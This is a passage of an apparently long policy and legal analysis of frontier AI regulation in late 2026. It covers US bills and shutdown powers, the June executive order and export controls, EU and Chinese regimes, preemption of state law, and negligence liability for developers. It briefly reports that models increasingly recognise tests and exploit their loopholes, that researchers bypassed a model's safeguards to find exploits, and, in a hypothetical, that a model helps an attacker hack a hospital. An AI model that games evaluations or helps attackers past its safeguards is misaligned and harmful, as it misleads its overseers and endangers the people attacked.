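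By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 has to start again.

In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, and states could adopt stronger protections. Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's text,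 so the details of this power could change.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, is more specific. Developers of the most powerful models would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in certain emergencies, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents qualify. (The proposed FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar power over imminent catastrophic risks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.)

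A company that ignored a shutdown order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would be about a ninth of its revenue. A company that earned most of its money from one model might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to switch the model off, at least until a court ordered it to comply.

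Shutdown duties have failed before. CSIS counts the one in California's SB 1047 among the bill's most controversial provisions, and found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left it out. The July intrusions gave the idea new support in Washington. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They also wanted models independently evaluated before companies deploy them, including internally.

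### What Washington did in June 2026

The White House briefly considered mandatory review after Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's senior economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. But the order President Trump signed on 2 June made review voluntary.

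The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government can help choose. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It gives officials no power to refuse a release, so a developer has no decision to appeal.

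Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and show attackers what the government fears, but secrecy about the procedure itself is harder to justify.

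Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the institutions it creates. Developers got a stronger reason to cooperate ten days later, on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and use it to find and exploit security flaws.

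According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, the export control led it to switch both models off for everyone.

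On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented".

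The letter's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was pending in Congress. One of the two provisions the department relied on concerns military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

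An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. The export control statute exempts such decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so they are harder to challenge than most government decisions. The withdrawal may also have left the court with little to decide, so the department could use the same legal theory again.

Anthropic complied but objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, all new releases would stop. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The episode supports that position, because officials could already stop a model within hours, but only under a law written for other purposes, without published criteria or a hearing.

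### Powers already in force in Europe and China

The European Commission has had a clearer blocking power since August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents, and it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or scientific experts warn of a systemic risk. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks the same fines as for other breaches.

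Before making such a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer has two months to challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, and can ask the court to suspend the decision in the meantime.

A recall works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model off. But a recall can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and if a model never reached the market, there may be nothing to withdraw.

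China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, the provider submits documents and test results to the provincial office, officials try out the model, and the national office completes the review. Although the process is called filing, a company can't safely launch until it has completed it.

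The accompanying technical standard requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The questions cover forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial violations and similar harms, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it would evade human control. The measures also exempt companies that use a model without offering it to the public, so China's system leaves out internal deployment almost entirely. The authorities had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, which suggests the requirement did not keep many companies out.

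### Drug approval and nuclear licensing

Supporters of licensing often point to how medicines are regulated. An American drug company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and normally wait 30 days before it tests a new drug on people. It then runs trials in three phases, usually starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA requires substantial evidence that the drug works and weighs its benefits against its risks. It aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting the application. If the FDA rejects the drug, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court. The health secretary can suspend an approved drug at once if it poses an imminent hazard.

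Nuclear power companies need permission earlier, before they build. On the traditional route, a company needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and then a separate licence to operate the reactor. NRC staff examine the design and site, an independent expert committee reviews the application, and nearby residents can seek a hearing. The NRC also stations inspectors at operating plants and can order an immediate shutdown. A construction permit is the better model for AI that a company uses only in-house, because it applies before there is anything to sell.

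Drug approval and nuclear licensing both depend on measurements that AI lacks. A drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated use, whereas a frontier model has millions of uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. Patients in a trial also consent to a risk that mostly falls on them, but OpenAI's July test harmed a company that had not consented. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for a model's behaviour. The NRC's benchmark for reactors is one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

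Simple testing doesn't fill the gap. If a model completes *n* independent, representative tasks without a dangerous failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that

failure rate < 3/*n* (approximately)

Ruling out a rate above one in a million would therefore take three million tests without a dangerous failure. At that rate, a service that handled a billion tasks a day could still fail dangerously a thousand times a day. The formula also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

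### Whether to license frontier models

The case for licensing rests on harms that cannot be reversed or paid for. A court order comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights or a model has helped someone release a pathogen, and the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. Nuclear law has special arrangements for such losses, but even full compensation cannot reverse deaths. Requiring permission in advance avoids both problems, provided the regulator can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

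At present, a regulator often can't tell whether a model is safe. Even METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, so a regulator that demanded strong proof of safety would refuse almost every licence. If it accepted weak proof, its licences would mean little and might reassure the public more than they should. This is a bigger problem than a shortage of staff, although that matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal under which federal experts would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement would depend on the agency's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

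Licences can also protect established companies, which have the lawyers and testing staff that a newcomer lacks. Romney's bill stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants (U.S. Senate, 2024). A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups from licensing. Licences are more likely to favour established companies if the regulator relies on those companies to write its tests.

Delay is a stronger objection. The FDA's target for a review is ten months, while Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. By the end of a ten-month review, anyone might be able to download a model about as good at hacking, and defenders would have lost time they could have spent using the closed model to fix their software. The 30 days in the June order fit the pace of development much better.

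Open-weight models from abroad limit what any national licence can achieve. The United States could forbid an American company to publish weights, but it could not stop a Chinese company from doing so outside US jurisdiction. Competition with China is a good argument against a slow American system that covers far more than the Chinese one, but a weaker argument against any review before release, because China already requires it.

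A statutory power to block particular models, with a short deadline and quick access to a court, seems to suit present knowledge better than a general licence. The government would have to show a specific danger, such as a model giving useful help with a biological weapon, and testers can sometimes show this. The power would miss dangers that tests don't reveal. Catching those before training would require either a licensing system that could measure them or a decision to stop certain development without measuring them.

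### Capability limits proposed by developers

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree among themselves to something close to a licence. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. To pass a limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

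OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a capability limit would be a minimum perplexity. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and, unlike training compute, would reflect gains from a more efficient training method.

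Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could then differ greatly in how well they hack.

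The exchange did not settle who would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate. If competitors judged each other, each would have a commercial reason to hold the others back, and an agreement to delay products could raise problems under competition law. A statute could give the decision to a regulator. The regulator would have to measure perplexity on its own secret text, because a developer could raise or lower its model's score by choosing the training data.

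## State and federal law in the United States

If Congress passed a law on frontier models, it would have to decide what happens to the state laws that already govern them. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called *preemption*. Congress can list in the law what states may not regulate. Even without such a list, a court can strike down a state rule that makes a federal rule impossible to obey, obstructs its purpose or regulates a field that Congress meant to leave to federal law alone.

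The wording of a federal law determines how much power the states keep. A federal *floor* lets states require more than the federal minimum, as they do with the minimum wage. A *ceiling* forbids them to set stricter rules than the federal one. A *freeze* suspends state rules for a fixed period, sometimes with no federal rule in their place. Congress can extend a freeze. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

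### Attempts to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress passed the annual defence act without it.

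In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules.

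The order could not displace a state statute by itself. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, not a president's instructions to officials. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within powers that Congress gave it. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is already invalid. The funding threat has a similar weakness, because Congress decides the conditions on federal grants. A state that lost broadband money over an AI safety law could argue that Congress never authorised that condition.

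In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, which the order had no power to do. It also recommended barring states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If damages count as a penalty, the restriction on penalising developers could block some claims for damages as well as fines.

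In its first major case, the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI in April against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the December order had singled out. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before the court ruled on that argument. The case concerned decisions such as hiring and lending, so it did little to show whether the frontier safety laws are valid.

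Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia failed in the state Senate in 2026 after a letter from the White House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Senate.

### The June draft

The most developed federal proposals come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

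It was unclear at first whether the draft bill would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. But a document from the office of Trahan, the bill's sponsor, listed them as laws that the draft would "federalize", and Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between federalizing a law and preempting it. The sponsor's document is the better guide, and it suggests that the states would have lost their own versions.

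In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks. The largest would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations of any federal AI law, a much wider group than California's act protects. Two of the three main sections on frontier models would have expired after three years, so many of the federal duties would have ended at about the same time as the freeze.

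### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

In July the sponsors replaced the freeze with a narrower but permanent limit on state law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the new bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt, because a court could read the clause as preserving duties that existed before the federal act.

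The bill uses the states' computation threshold of 10^26 operations but has its own financial tests. A *large* developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a *very large* developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a developer must meet both tests, a start-up without revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties, as in California.

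Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones would also need a federally licensed *independent verification organisation*, which would report at least every six months on whether the developers' safeguards were good enough. These duties would also cover models that a developer uses only in-house.

State frontier laws don't define how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, but this bill does. A very large developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and magnitude into account. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the safeguards are adequate if

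probability of catastrophe < $50 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 5%

Most people would find a risk close to 5% alarming. The developer and its customers might also get much of the benefit, while strangers bear the risk.

The bill's rules on incidents are stricter than the states'. A developer would have 72 hours to report any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, which closes the gap in California's law. The developer could owe $1 million for each day a violation continued. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue over violations, but a federal suit over the same violation would block or suspend theirs. This limits what a document from Trahan's office on the June draft had described as a safeguard against the federal government becoming "a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026)).

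The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding each time. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by other means. That would have made an action like the June export control letter harder to defend if its real purpose was to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

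### Trahan's revision

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would make the federal requirements a minimum instead of a maximum, so states could demand more. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, published the same day, took a similar approach.

The revision would also assign evaluators to developers. The July bill lets a developer choose among licensed verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat pollution experiment reduced this problem through random assignment. The revision would add corrective orders as well. Under the July bill, a very large developer must answer its verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting them and leaves the Commerce Department to decide by regulation when correction is mandatory.

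| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Trahan's revision (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced as H.R. 9925 | Summary of a revised bill |
| What developers must do | Publish safety frameworks; the largest also undergo audits twice a year | Publish frameworks and reports, report incidents, hire auditors; the largest also hire licensed verifiers | Work with assigned evaluators and obey corrective orders |
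| Effect on state law | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Permanent ceiling on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Federal floor |
| State law that survives | Laws on use and deployment | General laws, and rules on deployment, children and state procurement | Stricter state rules as well |
| Private suits | General tort law appears to survive | General tort law survives, but verifiers are largely immune | A floor would normally leave tort law in place |

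### What the July bill would leave to the states

Ordinary negligence claims should survive the FRONTIER Act. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked tort claims, because a damages award can impose a duty as effectively as a statute. The FRONTIER Act avoids that result by expressly preserving generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, which include negligence law.

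A licensed verifier would be immune from claims for losses in a catastrophe, even if it had missed the danger, unless it caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $2 billion in property could not sue the verifier, however careless the assessment. Immunity might draw more firms into a field with few qualified evaluators, but it would remove one of their main reasons to be careful.

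The bill doesn't list liability among the areas where states can't legislate, so a state could apparently make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It might even ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as a clause that New York dropped from the RAISE Act would have done, but a court could find that such a ban obstructed the federal scheme.

The bill leaves a gap in incident reporting for smaller models. Its ban on state reporting rules covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model, but the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. If thieves stole a dangerous biology model trained with 10^24 operations, its developer would have no duty to report the theft under the bill, and no state could require a report through a rule aimed at AI developers. The Commerce Department couldn't close the gap by lowering the computation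 threshold, because the bill only allows it to raise the threshold.

### Constitutional objections to the state laws

Even if Congress passes nothing, a developer could ask a court to strike down the state laws. One objection is that they violate the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a doctrine under which courts limit state interference with interstate trade because the Constitution gives Congress power over it. A state may not favour local businesses over out-of-state ones, and even a neutral law can fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

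A developer in Texas could argue that California cannot regulate how it trains a model in Texas. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2023 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which live in other states. The court rejected the idea that a law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The frontier laws also treat local and outside developers alike, and many of the companies they cover are Californian.

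New York's RAISE Act may be safer from legal challenge than California's SB 53 because it covers only models with a link to the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out. Read literally, SB 53 would cover a model that a Texas company trained in Texas and never offered in New York or California, but the RAISE Act would not. California could reply that its courts normally presume that state statutes don't govern conduct outside the state.

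The limit helps much less against a complaint about cost, because a model available throughout the country is also available in New York, so its developer must comply wherever it trained the model. If a court found part of either law invalid, the rest could survive, because both contain severability clauses.

*Compelled speech* may be the more serious objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but more sceptical of laws that make them express opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

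A developer could make the same argument about catastrophic risk. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is partly a matter of judgement, and having to publish an assessment may force a company to discuss a danger it considers speculative. The state could answer that it asks for the company's own procedures and test results without prescribing a conclusion. The duty to report incidents confidentially to officials is probably easier to defend than the duty to publish, since it resembles accident reporting in other industries.

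xAI has already made a compelled-speech argument against AB 2013, the Californian law that requires summaries of training data. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to block that law while the case continued. A federal act would end the dormant Commerce Clause dispute, because Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce. It would not end the free-speech dispute, since the First Amendment binds Congress too.

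### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of preemption argue that companies selling one product nationwide should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards in a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The Foundation for American Innovation also values the bill's flexibility, because licensed verifiers could change their methods without waiting for Congress to amend detailed technical standards.

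The three states' frontier laws impose heavily overlapping duties, so compliance cost is not yet a strong argument for displacing them. A developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's. The cost is small for companies that spend billions on computing, though it would grow if more states wrote conflicting rules. Accountability is a better argument for a national rule. Developers tend to adopt the strictest state's requirements everywhere, so California's legislators can in effect set policy for Texans, who did not elect them. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state office usually lacks.

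Opponents reply that only states have enacted safety duties for frontier developers. DLA Piper found that the June draft borrowed heavily from state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. If the July bill had been law in August, California could not have adopted the stronger monitoring rules that OpenAI requested after the Hugging Face hack, at least where those rules required disclosures, audits or incident reports.

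The July bill won over some of the draft's critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's protections for employees might survive, because the ceiling covers disclosures by developers, not their staff. But those protections apply to reports about breaches of SB 53, much of which would no longer apply.

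The July bill is substantively stronger than any of the state laws it would displace. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on whether Congress and the Commerce Department would keep the rules up to date, and Congress's record since 2023 gives little reason to expect that. A floor would achieve most of the same improvements without stopping a state from correcting a mistake, though developers might still face several sets of rules.

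### The new Congress

Unless H.R. 9925 passes this month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027, when Republicans will no longer control both chambers. The majority party in each chamber chooses its committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing, so the change makes another freeze without federal duties less likely. It also makes a floor like the one in Trahan's revision more likely, but is not enough to pass one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto a law that left the states free to go further.

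The change does not affect the December 2025 order. The Justice Department can keep challenging state laws, and Congress could stop those challenges by statute only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If Congress passes nothing before the end of the year, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress's term begins.

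## Negligence claims against developers

Whatever Congress decides about state AI laws, people and businesses harmed by a frontier model will probably still be able to sue its developer for negligence. To win, a claimant must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached this duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award damages for harm of that type.

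Suppose a man with little technical skill uses a general-purpose model to attack a hospital. The model finds a flaw in the hospital's network and writes code to exploit it. The attack wipes patient records, ruins several scanners and forces the hospital to cancel operations for three weeks, at a total cost of $80 million. The attacker has no money, so the hospital sues the model's developer.

### The duty to strangers

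A developer's duty of care extends to those who were never its customers, such as a hospital hacked using the developer's model, if the risk to them is foreseeable. A developer that tests its models for hacking ability would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

The bigger difficulty is that a criminal did the damage. Judges sometimes rule, before a jury hears the case, that a business has no duty to prevent customers from misusing an ordinary product. Ramakrishnan gives the example of car dealers, who need not check whether a buyer has a valid driving licence. A developer could ask for similar treatment because its model has many lawful uses. Some people in the industry think only companies that build specific applications should be liable. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but accepts that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. If a model taught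 a beginner to program and the beginner later became a thief, a claim against the developer should fail. The hospital has a better case because the model helped with the attack itself.

Negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage. Courts usually refuse compensation for *purely economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from either. The hospital can claim for the scanners and normally for the income it lost while they were broken. An ambulance company that lost business during the closure would usually get nothing. The wiped records are a harder case because courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If the attacker had only locked the hospital out of its booking software, the whole claim might fail.

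This limit prevents one accident from producing endless lawsuits, but it excludes much of the harm that software can cause. Ramakrishnan describes a "remedial black hole" in which a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a consumer and nobody is liable. Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a tort or crime if a person did it.

### Learned Hand's test

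The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, times the loss, *L*. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the comparison uses the reduction in probability:

*B* < (reduction in *P*) × *L*

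Suppose the developer could have spent $30 million on extra testing before release. The testing would have cut the chance of attackers using the model to cause $2 billion of damage from 3% to 1%:

$30 million < (3% − 1%) × $2 billion = $40 million

Omitting the testing was therefore careless. The calculation uses $2 billion, not the hospital's $80 million, because it counts the risk to everyone.

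The burden can include benefits that other people lose. If the testing delayed release by a month and cost customers $20 million in benefits, *B* would rise to $50 million and skipping the tests would be reasonable. Ramakrishnan considers this a major advantage of negligence over strict liability, because general-purpose models benefit many people who never pay the developer.

The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate of *P*, the probability of harm. If the risk without the testing was 2.4% instead of 3%, the expected saving falls to $28 million and the developer wins. Nobody can measure a new model's risk that precisely, because it has no accident record. The developer's own tests are the obvious evidence, but Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

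The jury must also judge the risk as it looked at release, even though it knows the attack happened. Fathom, an advocacy group, objects that non-expert judges and juries set the standard of care only after the injury, by which time the field has moved on. Lawyers usually argue about a particular omission, such as failing to test whether the model would help someone attack a medical network, and rarely put numbers into Hand's formula.

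A claimant does not always need to prove a particular omission. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that normally happens only through carelessness. In the classic example, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a pedestrian. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for models that clearly malfunction. This proposal would help the hospital if the model obviously broke the developer's own rules, but probably not if the attacker had disguised his requests as routine security work.

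### Evidence of reasonable care

The hospital's lawyers would compare the developer's conduct with common practice among developers, which is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry them. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The developer therefore cannot win merely by showing that its rivals skipped the same test. Custom would matter more if courts accepted legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma's suggestion of a professional standard like the one for doctors, who are usually not liable if they follow accepted practice.

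A published safety framework can help either side. If the developer promised in its framework to test for hacking ability and then skipped the tests, the hospital can argue that the developer itself thought them necessary. Keeping every promise is only weak evidence of care, because the developer wrote the promises. The hospital can also cite other developers' frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and if most of them take a precaution, the developer will find it hard to dismiss that precaution as impractical.

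In many states, violating a safety statute is negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of victim. The hospital might struggle to make this argument with California's SB 53. A late incident report would not have caused the attack. Skipping a promised test might have, but the developer could reply that the statute is aimed at catastrophes costing more than $1 billion, not at an $80 million attack.

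A developer that complies with SB 53 can still be found negligent, because courts normally treat safety statutes as a minimum. In the bill's findings, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the legislature states that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, so it evidently did not think that publishing documents would be enough.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary technical standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, already have legal force because courts ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common. This is right in principle, but a standard helps a claimant only if it is specific enough to show whether a developer breached it. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) quotes an earlier criticism that much of NIST's framework "remains underdetermined" and that the framework is not a checklist. An expert witness could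 use the framework to show that a developer should have assessed the risk of hacking, but not to show how many tests were enough.

### Whether the carelessness made a difference

The hospital must next show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the attack. The extra testing would have cut the risk from 3% to 1%, so it would have prevented about two attacks in three:

(3% − 1%) ÷ 3% ≈ 67%

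That is more likely than not, so the hospital can claim its full loss. Suppose instead that the missing precaution would have cost $10 million and cut the risk from 3% to 2%. Omitting it was careless, since it would have saved $20 million in expectation. But it would have prevented only one attack in three, so on those figures alone every victim's claim would fail.

Some courts require people who blame a chemical for their cancer to prove that exposure more than doubled the risk. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, expects AI cases to resemble such litigation, according to Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026).

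The developer will also argue that the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. If one in four of the attackers stopped by the testing would have succeeded with another tool, the 67% falls to 50% and the hospital loses. The expected saving in Hand's formula also falls to $30 million, no more than the testing cost. This defence gets stronger as a model ages and open-weight models catch up with it. The hospital could answer that an unskilled attacker would have failed with a weaker model, or that it would have fixed the flaw before a better model appeared.

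Many courts used to hold that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Courts now generally hold a defendant responsible if the risk of that crime was what made its conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock, for example, can be liable for a burglary. A developer may reply that nobody could have predicted the particular sequence of exploits that led to the harm, but courts usually ask only whether the defendant could foresee the general type of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on autonomous agents from the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that excusing developers because the route to the harm was novel misplaces responsibility.

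The opacity of AI models may be less of an obstacle to negligence claims than it seems. Even if nobody can explain why the model helped, a full record of the conversation would show what help it gave, and an expert could rerun the requests with the missing safeguard in place. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) points to litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. A federal court let the cases proceed in 2013 although the claimants' expert could not identify the exact software fault.

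Missing logs are a more serious problem. The developer may have deleted the attacker's conversation with the model under its normal privacy policy, or may never have had a record because the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for routine deletion before then.

### Dividing the fault

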